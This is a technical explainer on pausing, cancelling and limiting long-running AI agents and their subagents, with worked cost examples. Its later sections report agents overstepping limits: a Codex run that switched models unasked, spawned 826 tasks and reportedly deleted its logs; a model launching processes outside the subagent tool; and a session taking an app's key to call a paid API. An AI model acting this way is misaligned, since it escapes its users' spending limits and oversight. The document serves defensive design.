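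In Model Context Protocol's *Tasks*, the specification for these long calls, a task counts as "completed" even if the tool returned an error. A failed attempt to restart the payment service could therefore appear as a completed task, and the shop's program would have to read the result to detect the failure.

Cancelling is weaker in MCP than it used to be. In the November 2025 version, the server answered a cancel request with the task's state, but in the July 2026 version it only acknowledges the request (Vaswani, 2026, *Handle long-running MCP tool calls with the MCP Tasks extension*). The server doesn't have to stop the work, and the specification lets the client delete its own record of the task as soon as it has sent the request, even if the task is still running. The new version also dropped the command for listing tasks, so a client that loses a task's identifier has no standard way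 to find and cancel it.

In A2A, the call that sends a task doesn't return by default until the task ends or needs input (Ghumare, 2026, *A2A v1.0*). If the connection times out first, the caller may not have the identifier it needs to cancel the task. Developers can avoid this by setting `returnImmediately` to true. Cancelling a task that has already ended produces an error, so a program that repeats a cancel request should check the task's state before reporting a failure.

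A2A reached version 1.0 in March 2026 and is now fairly settled. MCP's tasks are newer and were experimental until MCP version 2026-07-28 made them an optional extension (Anthropic, *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude*, 2026). According to Model Context Protocol (2026), production use had shown that tasks needed a redesign, and support for them varies between client programs.

### How a pause works, step by step

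Toolkits that do have a pause usually build it in roughly this way:

1. The engineer presses pause, and the interface writes the request to the run's record in a database.
2. The agent's loop finishes its current step and checks the record. This point between steps is a safe point, because no work is half done.
3. The program saves a checkpoint with the task, the record of steps and any tool call that the model has chosen but the program has not yet made.
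4. The process exits, which frees the machine.
5. When the engineer presses resume, a worker changes the status from paused to running, loads the checkpoint and takes the next step.

The request has to go into shared storage because the process that receives it may not be the one running the agent. Before version 7, Helix Agents looked for the run only in the memory of the process that received the request, and returned an error if the run was elsewhere. It now writes the request to the stored state (*Interrupt and Resume*). The checkpoint needs shared storage for the same reason. With dendrux, an early-stage toolkit, a process on a different server can pick up the run (*Pause and resume*).

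The check in the second step is easy to get slightly wrong. In CodeSignal's programming lesson *Pausing and Resuming Agents Through API Calls*, the program reads the run's record after each step. If the status is "paused", the program saves everything except the status and ends the loop. Otherwise it saves everything, including the status "running". If the engineer's request to pause arrives between the read and the save, the program overwrites "paused" with "running" and the request is lost. A database can prevent this by locking the record, or by rejecting a save if the record has changed since the program read it.

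Resuming has a similar problem. Two workers may try to resume the same run because the engineer pressed the button twice or a webhook arrived twice. Ghumare advises programs that receive A2A notifications to expect duplicates. One conditional database command can settle which worker continues:

`UPDATE runs SET status = 'running' WHERE id = 17 AND status = 'paused'`

The command is atomic, so nothing else can change the record between the check and the update. The first worker's command changes one record. The second worker's command changes nothing because the status is no longer "paused", so that worker stops. If the program read the status in one command and wrote it in another, both workers could read "paused" and email the customers.

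The winning worker might then crash, leaving the run marked "running" although no worker is running it. A common remedy is a lease, a claim on the run that expires unless the worker keeps renewing it. If the lease is too short, a slow worker may still be sending emails when another takes over.

### Pausing the shop's agent at four moments

Suppose the shop's agent has traced the fault to the previous evening's release and is about to email the 400 customers whose orders failed. If the engineer pauses the agent, that will prevent only the emails that haven't been sent when the pause takes effect.

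Before the model call, the agent is idle and the checkpoint holds the result of the last tool call, so pausing here leaves nothing new to undo. The engineer can add information for the model to read when the run resumes. Side effects of earlier steps, such as a restart of the payment service, remain.

If the shop's own program makes the tool calls, no email has gone out while the model is still writing its reply, because the program waits for the complete reply. The program can discard the partial reply and ask again later, although the shop may have to pay for the discarded tokens and the model may choose a different action. Stopping mid-reply is less safe if the provider makes the tool calls. OpenAI advertises that a single Responses call can run a workflow of several steps with built-in tools. Side effects may then occur while the shop's program is still waiting for the reply, and the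 program has no safe point to stop between them.

Just before the tool call, the model has chosen the recipients and written the email, but the program hasn't sent it. Pausing here, as Dex wanted, lets the engineer read the exact text and approve, change or reject it. The checkpoint must include the pending call. Otherwise, the resumed program will ask the model again and may send an email the engineer never saw.

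During the tool call, some of the emails have already gone out, so the engineer can at best prevent the rest and send a correction. A database, by contrast, can undo an unfinished transaction, a group of changes that it applies together or not at all. Interrupting a restart of the payment service could leave the shop unable to take payments, so it is better to let the restart finish. After any interruption, the agent needs to find out how far the tool got before trying again.

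### Asking a program to stop and forcing it

A pause that waits for a safe point is cooperative, since it works only if the program reaches that point. If the agent is stuck in a tool call that never returns, the pause request can stay in the database indefinitely.

Unix operating systems, such as Linux, have separate signals for requesting that a process end and for forcing it to. A process that receives SIGTERM can clean up before ending, or it can ignore the signal. The same is true of SIGINT, which Ctrl+C sends. SIGKILL ends the process without letting it run any more of its own code, and the process can't catch, block or ignore it. Two similar signals pause a process. It can ignore SIGTSTP, which Ctrl+Z sends, but not SIGSTOP. SIGCONT resumes a paused process.

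SIGSTOP freezes a process at whatever point it has reached and doesn't save a checkpoint. The process exists only in one machine's memory, so a restart destroys the run. Its network connections may also time out while it is frozen. SIGSTOP is therefore useful for pausing an agent immediately but a poor way to keep one paused overnight.

Eino, an open-source toolkit for agents, combines the two approaches. CloudWeGo's *Agent Cancel and TurnLoop Quick Start* lists three modes for stopping an agent: immediately, after the current model call, or after all current tool calls. A developer can also combine the last two, so the agent stops at whichever point comes first. Stopping after the model call provides the pause that Dex found missing in 2025, between choosing a tool and using it.

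The developer can set a time limit, such as five seconds. If the agent has not reached a safe point by then, Eino stops it immediately. Eino reports to the program that requested the stop whether the agent stopped at a safe point, was still running when the time ran out or had already finished. CloudWeGo recommends always setting a limit, because an agent in a long call may never reach a safe point. By default, the stop applies only to the main agent, not to its subagents.

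No single limit suits every tool. If the shop's email tool sends 50 messages a minute, a five-second limit would cut it off after about four more, and a ten-minute limit would let all 400 go out. A log query can safely have a short limit, but a database repair may need a long one.

### Durable execution and repeated actions

A program can also stop because it crashes. Durable execution lets it continue afterward without repeating finished work. Restate's *A remote control for your agents* (2026) describes a version in which the system records each completed step and its result in a log called a journal. After a crash, the program restarts from the beginning, but it uses the stored result for each step in the journal instead of running that step again. After the last entry, it runs the remaining steps normally.

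Suppose the shop's agent has queried the logs, checked the latest release and restarted the payment service when its machine fails. A new worker replays those three steps from the journal in moments, without paying for the model calls or restarting the service a second time. The stored model replies matter because a model may answer the same question differently the second time. The rest of the program has to be repeatable too. If it chooses a path based on the current time, for example, the replay may reach a step that doesn't match the journal.

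The journal also makes it possible to restart a run from a chosen step. In Restate's example, three people have approved an insurance claim before a bug in the currency conversion makes the run fail. The developer fixes the bug and restarts the run from the conversion, so the reviewers don't have to approve the claim again.

The journal alone can't ensure that each side effect happens exactly once. If the agent sends an email and crashes before it writes the journal entry, the replay will send the email again. If it writes the entry first and crashes before sending, the replay will skip the email and the customer will never get it. Developers commonly accept the risk of repeating an action and try to make the repetition harmless.

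They can do this with an idempotency key, a unique label for one intended action. The shop's program might label an email "run 17, step 6, customer 212" and send that label with the message. The mail service stores the labels it has handled. If the same label arrives again, the service returns the earlier result without sending another email. Every attempt must use the same label to prevent duplicates, so the program must either derive it from the run and step or save it before the first attempt.

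The receiving service must also support such keys and still have them stored when the run resumes. But a key based on the step number only prevents the program from repeating an action. If the model loses track of having emailed the customer and emails them again in step 9, the new step has a new key. A key based on the purpose, such as "apology for order 5531", would also catch this.

### Four designs compared

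Restate's pause is meant for operators, who can pause every run of a service with one command, for instance during database maintenance. The runs stop wherever they are, but the journal only contains completed steps, so an interrupted step starts over when its run resumes. Idempotency keys therefore matter more than they do when runs pause at a safe point.

OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, has a much simpler design. Another thread of the same program, running alongside the agent, calls `conversation.pause()` to pause it. The program calls `conversation.run()` again to resume.

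Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK) can handle pauses that last for days. In *Build Long-running AI agents that pause, resume, and never lose context*, Saboo and Dong (2026) use ADK to build an agent that prepares for a new employee's first day. The agent sends a welcome packet, then waits for the employee to sign documents and later for a laptop to arrive. A database stores which of six stages the agent has reached. The process can shut down completely while the agent waits, and a webhook restarts it when the documents are signed.

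| Design | What triggers the stop | Where the run stops | How it continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google ADK example | The agent reaches a stage that depends on an outside event | After the tool call that starts the wait | A webhook updates the stage and wakes the agent |
| OpenHands | Another thread calls `pause()` | Partway through the task | The program calls `run()` again |
| Restate | An operator or a program sends a command | Wherever the run is | Replay of completed steps, then a retry of the interrupted one |
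| Eino | Another part of the program calls a cancel function | After a model call, after tool calls or immediately | From a checkpoint, if the developer has set up storage |

These designs all pause runs that already exist. If alerts keep starting new investigations, the shop also has to pause whatever starts them. Anthropic's *Pause Deployment* describes such a control for deployments, which are agents configured to start sessions by themselves, for example on a schedule. The record shows whether someone paused the deployment by hand or an error triggered the pause automatically.

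### How much happens before a stop takes effect

Even a control that works perfectly takes time. The delay has four parts. Detection is the time until someone or something notices the problem, and decision is the time it takes to choose to stop the run. Delivery is the time until the request reaches the agent. Completion is the time that work in flight then takes to end. The overshoot, or what the run spends after it should have stopped, is

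overshoot = spending rate × (detection + decision + delivery + completion)

Suppose the shop's agent gets stuck while it and its investigations are spending $2 a minute. A monitor raises an alarm after 5 minutes. The engineer on call takes 10 minutes to wake up, read the alarm and press stop. The request takes half a minute to reach the agent, and the last calls take 2 minutes to finish. The total delay is 17.5 minutes, so the overshoot is $35. Delivering the request instantly would save $1. An automatic rule that stopped the agent without waiting for the engineer would save $20, but it would sometimes stop a run that would have succeeded.

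The total time for delivery and completion matters more than the split between them, which depends on the design. If the agent only checks for requests between steps, the time left in the current step counts as delivery. In Eino, the request arrives at once and the wait for a safe point counts as completion.

The formula assumes a constant rate of spending. If the agent keeps opening investigations and its spending doubles every five minutes, the same delay costs about $149. Keeping the delay short therefore matters much more when a run keeps starting new work than when it repeats the same work.

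The same calculation applies to side effects. At 50 emails a minute, the shop's agent needs 8 minutes to email 400 customers. With a delay of 17.5 minutes, it would send every email before the stop took effect. Even if the monitor detected the first email instantly, the other three parts of the delay would add up to 12.5 minutes. Only an approval before the tool call or an automatic limit inside the tool would block the emails in time.

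### What goes out of date during a long pause

Besides old findings, a checkpoint can hold a plan that has since become harmful. Suppose the shop's agent pauses at 2 a.m. to ask for permission to "return to the previous release". A colleague fixes the fault and publishes a new release at 7 a.m., and the engineer approves the request at 9 a.m. The previous release is now the faulty one, so the agent would break the checkout again. The request would be safer if it named the exact release, or if the agent checked whether the checkout was still broken before acting.

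Approvals can become outdated. *Non-blocking human-in-the-loop agents* (Caldeira, 2026) describes an agent that asks permission to run a script that deletes data from a database. The server gives the agent's program a signed token that names the database and the script, then closes the connection. When the person answers, the program sends the token back with the answer. The server refuses to act if the token is more than five minutes old or if the database or script is different. This prevents someone from reusing an old approval for another action. But people can take hours to answer, so a five-minute limit may mean asking them again. The token also identifies the script only by name, so somebody could edit the script between the question and the answer.

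Passwords, files and permissions may disappear too. Anthropic's list of errors that automatically pause a deployment includes a missing file, a missing credential store and a network rule that blocks one of the agent's tools. Genkit's *Agent interrupts* describes two ways to continue after a pause. With `respond`, the program supplies the tool's result, such as a person's approval, and the tool does not run again. With `restart`, the tool runs again and can use new credentials or check current conditions. After a long pause, `restart` is usually better for anything that depends on the shop's current state. But `restart` has to use the original inputs, so if the target has changed, the model needs to make a new tool call.

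The model may also misread its own history. Saboo and Dong report that a model that resumes after three days with a long conversation record often invents steps, such as approvals that nobody gave, but they provide no figures. Their solution is to put the current stage in the model's instructions each time it resumes. In their code, the order of the stages is mostly an instruction to the model, although they describe the stages as enforcing it. The tool that sends the welcome packet doesn't check the stage first. Blocking the tool from running at the wrong stage would enforce the order more reliably.

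Finally, the saved state may expire. An MCP server can delete a task once its stated lifetime has passed. For some customers with strict data-retention settings, OpenAI deletes background responses after about ten minutes. An engineer who plans to return in the morning needs to know how long the system keeps a run. If the checkout is working again by then, it may be simpler to cancel the old run and start a new one only if the fault returns.

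## 2025 and 2026: agents that start other agents

Cancelling the shop's agent achieves little if it has already started 20 others that keep working. This became a practical problem in 2025 and 2026, when AI companies released products in which one agent hands parts of its task to subagents. The programmer and blogger Willison (2026) noted that coding agents widely supported subagents by March 2026.

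### Why developers let agents delegate

One reason is speed, since the shop's agent can check the latest release, the database and the card processor at the same time by giving each to a separate subagent. The other reason is context. An agent that reads 40 logs fills its context with text it will mostly never need again, which buries the useful parts. OpenAI's *Subagents* calls this "context pollution". A subagent can read the logs in its own context and return a short summary.

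Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system*, from June 2025, describes an early product of this kind. A lead agent plans the research, starts several subagents that search the web in parallel, reads their reports and decides whether to start more. When asked for all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500, the system split up the work and found the answers, while a single agent searching for one thing at a time failed. On Anthropic's internal test, the system did 90.2% better than a single agent.

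Anthropic found that, compared with a chat, a single agent typically uses about 4 times as many tokens and a multi-agent system about 15 times as many. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information online, token use alone explained 80% of the variation in performance. Some of the gain from delegation may therefore come from using more tokens, and Anthropic's comparison does not separate that effect from the effect of dividing the work among agents.

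Early versions started 50 subagents for simple queries and searched endlessly for sources that did not exist. They also divided work badly. After a vague instruction to research the semiconductor shortage, one subagent studied the car industry's 2021 chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains.

Anthropic dealt with over-delegation mostly by rewriting the prompts. The new instructions recommend one agent and 3 to 10 tool calls for a simple fact, two to four subagents for a comparison, and more than ten subagents only for complex research. Anthropic reports that this helped but does not give a failure rate. A prompt can make over-delegation rarer, but it can't cap the number of agents, because that number still depends on the model's estimate of how complex each request is.

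### How current products delegate

In 2025, Anthropic's lead agent had to wait for each group of subagents to finish and could not redirect them while they ran. Claude Code, the company's coding agent, now starts subagents in the background by default, so the main agent continues working and receives each result later, according to Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*. Subagents can also start their own subagents.

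OpenAI no longer always requires a user's request before an agent starts subagents. An earlier version of its *Subagents* guide says that Codex starts them only when the user explicitly asks. According to OpenAI's current guide, a request in a project's instruction file is also enough, and ChatGPT can delegate without being asked on Ultra, its highest reasoning setting, if parallel work would clearly help. Vaughan (2026), in *Rollout Token Budgets and Multi-Agent Delegation*, quotes the message that a similar mode in Codex adds to the model's context, under which any earlier instruction to wait for a user's request "no longer applies".

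Subagents can use many more tokens for a small improvement in results. *The Ultra Mode Trade-Off* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that Ultra raised the score of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a test of command-line tasks from 88.8% to 91.9%. Vaughan estimates that an ordinary Codex session uses 50,000 to 150,000 tokens and that an Ultra session with four subagents uses 300,000 to 900,000. Vaughan also cites a bug report that subagents ran on the expensive Sol model even when the user had assigned them a cheaper one.

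Subagents use even more tokens if they inherit a long conversation. *Sub Agents are Fully Hydrating Parents Context*, a post on OpenAI's forum, describes two machines that ran the same setup overnight. One started 360 subagents from an old session with a long history, and used 2.6 times as much of its allowance as the other, which started 352 from a new session. Another user found in Codex's source code that a new subagent receives most of its parent's conversation by default. If each receives 100,000 tokens, 360 subagents read 36 million tokens before they do any work. The inherited history is a plausible explanation for the difference, though this was not a controlled comparison.

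### How the numbers grow

Suppose every agent starts b others, down to d levels below the first. The first level has b agents, the second has b², and so on, so the total including the first agent is

1 + b + b² + … + b^d = (b^(d+1) − 1)/(b − 1)

The formula holds for any b except 1, where the total is simply d + 1.

| Children per agent | 1 level | 2 levels | 3 levels | 4 levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
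| 2 | 3 | 7 | 15 | 31 |
| 4 | 5 | 21 | 85 | 341 |
| 10 | 11 | 111 | 1,111 | 11,111 |

If each agent starts four others, three levels below the first agent bring the total to 85 agents, and a fourth level brings it to 341. Most of the agents are in the bottom level, so leaving out the fourth level avoids 256 of the 341.

Real trees are usually less full than this. Microsoft's *Deep Investigation* describes a product much like the shop's agent. The product forms two to four hypotheses about a fault and tests up to three at once. A hypothesis that the evidence supports can lead to more specific ones, up to three levels deep. If an investigation started with four hypotheses and each supported one led to four more, there would be 84 in total if the evidence supported all of them, but only about 12 if it supported one in four, with four at each level.

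### Investigations that set off investigations

When there is no fixed depth, the important number is R, the average number of new investigations that each investigation creates. One investigation leads to R others on average, those lead to R², and so on. If R is below 1, the expected total is

1 + R + R² + … = 1/(1 − R)

That gives 10 investigations when R is 0.9 and 100 when R is 0.99. If R is 1 or more, the expected total is unbounded.

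The shop's agent could reach that point through its own queries. Suppose each investigation makes 30 heavy database queries, and each query has a 3% chance of slowing the database enough to raise an alert, which starts another investigation. R is 30 × 0.03 = 0.9. If a developer makes the agent slightly more thorough, so that it makes 33 queries, R rises to 0.99 and the expected total rises from 10 investigations to 100. With 34 queries, R is 1.02. R would probably also rise as investigations pile up, since a busy database is easier to overload.

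A test on five alerts could easily miss the problem. If the number of new investigations that each investigation starts follows a Poisson distribution, a standard model for independent events, about 41% of first investigations lead to no others when R is 0.9. But the total number of investigations per alert has a standard deviation of 30, three times the mean, so a few alerts will start very long chains. Even when R is 1.02, about 96% of chains die out.

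A depth limit does not help here, because the alert system starts each new investigation as a separate run with no parent. Microsoft's product can also start without anyone's approval when an incident matches a rule. It asks for approval when a user requests an investigation in chat, and cancels the request if nobody answers within ten minutes. The shop could label each database query with the number of the investigation that made it. Any alert caused by the query would then join that investigation instead of starting another.

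### The Morris worm

In November 1988, a program disrupted the early internet. Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, had written it to spread from computer to computer. It multiplied even though it checked whether each computer already had a copy and normally installed itself only if there was none, as a US appeals court explained in *United States v. Morris* (1991).

Morris expected some administrators to protect their computers by making them falsely report that a copy was already running. The program therefore ignored that answer one time in seven. But copies checked the same computers far more often than he had expected, and many machines slowed to a halt or crashed.

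The formula for R roughly explains why. Once nearly every computer has a copy, a copy that makes k checks produces k/7 new ones on average, so R reaches 1 at seven checks. A rule that blocks six out of seven duplicates therefore contains the growth only if each copy makes fewer than seven attempts. Similarly, a system that blocks most duplicate investigations can still let them multiply if agents keep trying to open them.

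### The Codex run of July 2026

On 10 July 2026, Codex reportedly started 826 tasks in response to one prompt. *OpenAI Agent Spends $78,000 Unsupervised, Deletes Logs* (Cross, 2026) gives what appears to be the user's account. The user had asked Codex to check a product's interface using GPT-5.5 at a medium setting. Codex switched to GPT-5.6 Sol with Ultra without asking, and the work spread to login systems, security audits and release preparations. The user, who had set no spending limits or alerts, put the cost at $78,000.

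No bill or public reply from OpenAI confirms the cost or the number of tasks. Cross reports that the agent deleted most of its logs, so both figures are hard to check and the cause is unknown. The article is also inconsistent about whether the alpha (early test) version was the model or the Codex program.

The token count also casts doubt on the estimate. One group of 104 tasks reportedly recorded 147.9 billion tokens, which would cost about $740,000 at the $5 per million input tokens that Vaughan gives for Sol. Providers charge less for text that a model has recently processed, but even if they charged a tenth of the usual price for every token, the group would cost about $74,000. That would leave only $4,000 for the other 722 tasks. The estimate is possible, but it needs a better explanation than Cross gives.

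Cross blames the lack of a depth limit and a step cap. A depth limit alone might not have helped, because one agent can start all 826 tasks at a depth of one. OpenAI's earlier guide gives a default depth of one and a maximum of six open threads. If each task took ten minutes, six threads could finish all 826 in about 23 hours.

### Limits on depth and number

A depth limit is easy to enforce. Claude Code allows three layers of subagents by default and removes the tool for starting more at the third, so a subagent at that layer normally has to do the work itself, regardless of its prompt. OpenAI warned that raising Codex's depth limit could turn broad instructions into "repeated fan-out". Its current guide lists a setting for the number of agents open at once but none for depth.

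Depth limits don't control width. Three levels allow 85 agents if each starts four others, but 1,111 if each starts ten.

A concurrency limit restricts how many agents run at the same time. Claude Code's default is 20, but Anthropic states that it does not limit how many can run over a whole session. If each subagent takes five minutes, 20 slots allow 5,760 subagents a day. Resuming finished subagents can exceed the limit, because Claude Code doesn't check for a free slot first, and the limit does not apply in sessions that use a setting called ultracode.

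If the system makes new agents wait for a free slot once it reaches the limit, 20 agents may fill every slot while each waits for a child that cannot start, and none will ever finish. Claude Code avoids this by returning an error with an instruction to the model not to retry.

The shop could add a limit on the total number of agents, for example 30 per alert. The system would keep one counter for the whole tree and reduce it each time an agent starts another. Giving every agent its own allowance of 30 would not work, because each new agent could start 30 more.

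Even a limit on the total number of agents doesn't limit how much work they do, because some agents do far more than others. *One turn of our Claude Code agent used 3.57 billion tokens*, by rulestack, describes a single prompt that kept Claude Code running for 23 hours. Of the 3.57 billion tokens, 22 long-lived agents used 2.34 billion, an average of about 106 million each. A limit of 30 agents would have allowed all 22. A token budget shared by all the agents, which Codex offers, covers this case better.

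### Avoiding duplicate work

A system can also prevent the same task from starting twice by giving each task an idempotency key based on its purpose, such as "payment service, timeouts, 5 March". If two alerts with the same key arrive together, the first starts an investigation and the system adds the second to it as a note.

Deciding which tasks are the same is difficult. "Payment timeouts" and "slow checkout" may describe one fault but produce different keys. A broader key, such as "checkout", would match both, but would also block the investigation of a second, unrelated fault that night. The key also needs to expire, or the shop will ignore the same fault if it returns a week later.

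Claude Code's agent teams instead use a shared list, from which several sessions claim tasks (Anthropic). Claiming prevents two sessions from doing the same entry, but an agent can still add an entry that repeats another in different words. The system also needs a lease, which is a claim that expires, to free a task if the session that claimed it crashes.

### Cancelling a whole tree

To cancel an agent's descendants, a system needs a register that records each run's parent. Codex uses paths for this, according to Shi, a blogger who studied its source code. If the agent `/root` starts a task named `database`, the new agent's path is `/root/database`, which identifies both the agent and its parent.

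The shop's register might look like this at 2:20 a.m.:

| Run | Parent | Task | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | None | Find out why checkout is failing | Running |
| 18 | 17 | Check last night's release | Completed |
| 19 | 17 | Check the database | Running |
| 20 | 17 | Check the card processor | Running |
| 21 | 19 | Find the slowest queries | Running |
| 22 | 18 | Test the previous release | Running |

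If the engineer cancels run 17, a simple program might list 17's running children, 19 and 20, and cancel them. It would miss run 21, which is one level further down, and run 22, whose parent has already finished. In one configuration of Claude Code, for example, a nested subagent can outlast the agent that started it.

New agents can also appear while the cancellation is under way. If run 19 starts run 23 just after the program makes its list, run 23 will escape. A more reliable procedure is:

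1. Mark run 17 as cancelling. From then on, the system refuses to start any agent that has run 17 among its ancestors.
2. Follow the register down through every level, including runs that have finished, and send a cancel request to each run that is still active.
3. Wait for each run to confirm that it has stopped.
4. Kill any run that has not stopped by a deadline.

The system must check whether any ancestor has been cancelled and add the new run to the register in one atomic operation, or a cancellation could arrive between the two steps. It should also register a run before starting it, because a crash after starting but before registering would leave the run without a record.

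The first step matters most when a tree is growing fast. If 20 agents each start another every five minutes, the tree gains four agents a minute. An engineer who cancels one every 20 seconds stops only three a minute, so the tree keeps growing.

Nous Research's *Public Subagent Lifecycle API* covers part of this procedure for developers who extend Hermes, the company's agent. Starting a child returns a handle, a record that the developer's program can use to check on the child, redirect it or cancel it. Cancelling is cooperative, and the state changes from `CANCEL_REQUESTED` to `CANCELLED` only once the child has stopped. The handles are lost when Hermes restarts. The restart also ends the children, but anything they started on another machine may continue, and the old handles can't reach it.

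Users can't always stop the whole tree of agents at once, so they need to know which agents a stop button affects. OpenAI's guide describes a panel in code editors that can stop all running subagents, but ChatGPT's web sidebar can't stop or redirect an individual one. By default, Eino stops only the main agent.

### Leases

A cancel request can't reach an agent on a disconnected machine. The leases that free a crashed worker's run can also solve this problem if each agent must stop when its lease expires. Cary Gray and David Cheriton introduced leases in 1989 to keep copies of files consistent across computers.

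The shop's system could give each subagent a 60-second lease, with the subagent requesting a renewal every 20 seconds. Before renewing a lease, the system checks the register. If the engineer has cancelled run 17, the system does not renew the lease of any descendant of that run. If a subagent loses its connection, it gets no renewals and stops within a minute.

A central system should renew all the leases, because delays add up if each parent renews its own children's. When the main agent crashes, its children can continue for up to 60 seconds and renew their own children's leases during that time. With three levels below the main agent, the lowest agents may keep working for three minutes.

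The length of the lease involves the same compromise as any automatic stop. A ten-second lease would stop healthy agents whenever the network was briefly slow, while a ten-minute lease would let a disconnected agent send 500 emails at 50 a minute. The program around the model has to enforce the lease by checking it before every tool call. The program could still freeze after the check and make the call once the lease has expired. To prevent this, each lease can have a number that the agent includes in its requests, and the mail service has to reject requests whose number belongs to an expired lease.

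Leases do not stop a runaway tree if its agents are working normally. Unless someone cancels the tree, all 341 agents will request renewals and get them. The shop could require more for renewal, such as an engineer confirming every hour that the work is still useful, but overnight investigations would then end if the engineer were asleep.

### Work outside the register

All of these controls are designed for agents that start other agents through the official tool, but an agent that can run commands can start work in other ways. According to a bug report that Vaughan relays, GPT-5.6 Sol started new Codex processes from the command line instead of using the subagent tool. The model wrote that the usual method "does not provide those guarantees as precisely". Vaughan thinks it did this to control the new processes' model and permissions. A six-subagent limit that applied only to the official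 tool would not count these processes.

An agent can also start programs that aren't agents, which a register of agents would not list. In *My codex session hit its subscription limit*, another user of OpenAI's forum describes splitting a large image and video job across ten Codex sessions. When one session reached the user's subscription limit, it wrote scripts that called OpenAI's paid API directly. The scripts made 1,917 requests in a day.

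The operating system can stop some of this work. If the shop runs each investigation in a container, a closed-off environment for a group of programs, stopping the container stops every process inside it, whether or not the agent registered it. Stopping the container does not stop a job the agent started on another machine or a schedule it created with a cloud provider. For those, the shop can give each investigation its own short-lived passwords and keys, and revoke them when it cancels the run.

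Revoking a key issued to a session works only if the agent can't find other keys. The forum user's session took the key for the user's app from a settings file in the folder where it was working. Revoking a key issued to the session would have had no effect, and revoking the app's key could have broken the app.

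## What runs without limits have cost

A single agent can run up a large bill without starting any others, because the user pays for the whole context again at every step. Vaughan (2026), in *Agentic Coding in the Wild*, summarises data from 13.5 million coding sessions in which the median model call had 68,000 tokens of input and 247 of output. In another article, Vaughan (2026) reports that Bai and colleagues found that agents' coding tasks use about 1,000 times as many tokens as a chat about code, again mostly because of input.

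### How cost grows with length

The formula given earlier for Bisheng's search loop applies to any run whose context grows steadily. If the context starts at c tokens and each step adds g, step k reads c + (k − 1)g tokens, so n steps read

nc + gn(n − 1)/2

tokens in total. The first term is the original text, which the model reads n times. The second is everything the agent has added since, and it grows roughly with the square of the number of steps.

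If the first step reads 10,000 tokens (c) and each later step reads 2,000 more than the one before (g), a 100-step run reads 10.9 million tokens and a 200-step run reads 41.8 million. At an illustrative price of $5 per million input tokens, the shorter run costs $54.50 and the longer one $209. The first step costs 5 cents and the 200th costs $2.04.

If the shop's agent finds the faulty release at step 20, it has spent $2.90. If it then keeps looking for causes until step 200, it spends another $206.10 on unnecessary work.

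The formula assumes that every step adds the same amount, but real steps vary a lot, and a long step costs more the earlier it comes. If the agent reads a 50,000-token log at step 10 of a 200-step run, the next 190 steps all reread it, which adds $47.50. Reading the same log at step 190 adds $2.50.

### Caching and compression

Two techniques reduce these costs. The first is caching. A model calculates internal values for each token it reads, and the provider can save those values for a while. If the next request begins with exactly the same text, the provider reuses them and charges less. OpenAI charges 10% of the usual price for cached input, according to *Why Codex burns a weekly limit in a day*, a September 2026 analysis by the software company Relux Works. OpenAI's *Codex rate card* prices new input, cached input and output separately and adds up the three amounts.

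Caching suits agents because each request mostly repeats the previous one. In the example, a perfect cache would leave 208,000 tokens at full price in a 100-step run and 408,000 in a 200-step run, cutting the bills to $6.39 and $22.74. This saves almost 90%, but doubling the length of the run still multiplies its cost by 3.6.

Rereading can also remain the largest part of the bill. When cached input costs a tenth as much per token as new input, the total spent on each is equal once there is ten times as much cached input as new. The example passes that point at step 18. baarse's *What I Learned After Burning 3.3B Tokens on a Long Refactor* reports 75.5 times as much cached input as new input in a long job of restructuring code. At a tenth of the price, rereading would account for about 88% of that job's input cost. QVeris' *The Longer You Use Codex, the More You Need to Save Tokens* estimates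 that a session of 119.7 million tokens would have cost about $79 at standard prices, though its author had a subscription and did not pay that amount. Output made up less than 0.2% of that session's tokens.

The second technique is context compression, where the program replaces the older part of the record with a summary. If it does this every 25 steps and cuts the context to 20,000 tokens (the original 10,000 plus a summary of the same length), the model reads 4.35 million tokens over 100 steps and 9.03 million over 200, including what it reads to write the summaries. The cost now rises roughly in proportion to the number of steps.

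| Input cost at $5 per million tokens | 100 steps | 200 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Neither technique | $54.50 | $209.00 |
| Caching only | $6.39 | $22.74 |
| Compression only | $21.75 | $45.15 |
| Both | $3.25 | $6.67 |

The last row assumes that the original 10,000 tokens stay in the cache. The table leaves out the cost of output, and compression adds to that cost because the longer run needs seven summaries, totaling 70,000 tokens. Each summary also changes the text that follows the original instructions, so the provider has to process that part again at full price.

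A summary can leave out something the agent needs later, and the agent then has to query the logs again. GitHub's *How we make AI coding more cost efficient without sacrificing task quality* similarly warns that short tool results can lead to extra calls if they omit necessary information. A later article also titled *Agentic Coding in the Wild* (Vaughan, 2026) describes an experimental Codex feature that lets the agent choose when to clear its context, without a summary. The end of a subtask is a good time to do this. Once the shop's agent has ruled out the card processor, it no longer needs the processor's logs, but it does need a note of that finding.

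### Paying an agent to wait

Agents often wait for a test, a repair or another agent to finish. If the program wakes the agent when the result arrives, the wait uses no tokens. If the agent instead keeps checking for the result (polling), it rereads its context at every check. With a context of C tokens, a wait of T minutes and a check every d minutes, polling uses about C × T/d tokens.

Suppose the shop's agent has a context of 200,000 tokens and is waiting for a database repair that takes 30 minutes. Checking every 15 seconds takes 120 steps and uses 24 million tokens. Checking every five minutes uses 1.2 million, but the agent may learn of the repair almost five minutes late. A notification needs one step and 200,000 tokens. A tool can also check the database every second in ordinary code, without involving the model, and return only when the repair is done.

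Relux Works found an expensive case of polling in Codex's goal mode, which keeps an agent working towards a goal without new prompts. While one agent waited for its subagents, goal mode restarted it 173 times in 48 minutes, and the agent reread between 120,000 and 470,000 tokens each time. The waiting ended only when the model's provider rejected further requests.

According to Relux Works, goal mode restarted the model 0.03 seconds after each turn and treated an agent as waiting only if the model had just checked a running process. Codex had a tool for pausing but by default offered it only to GPT-6 Astra. Other models had no efficient way to wait, so they kept checking.

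The company then examined its archive of 3,808 Codex sessions from July to September 2026. The 52 sessions that used goal mode accounted for half of the 59.2 billion input tokens. They averaged about 569 million tokens each, compared with about 8 million for the other sessions. An hour of waiting used 83 million to 188 million tokens, when half a million could have been enough. At the illustrative prices above, that hour would cost roughly $50 to $113 if 97.8% of the input came from the cache, as it did across the whole archive.

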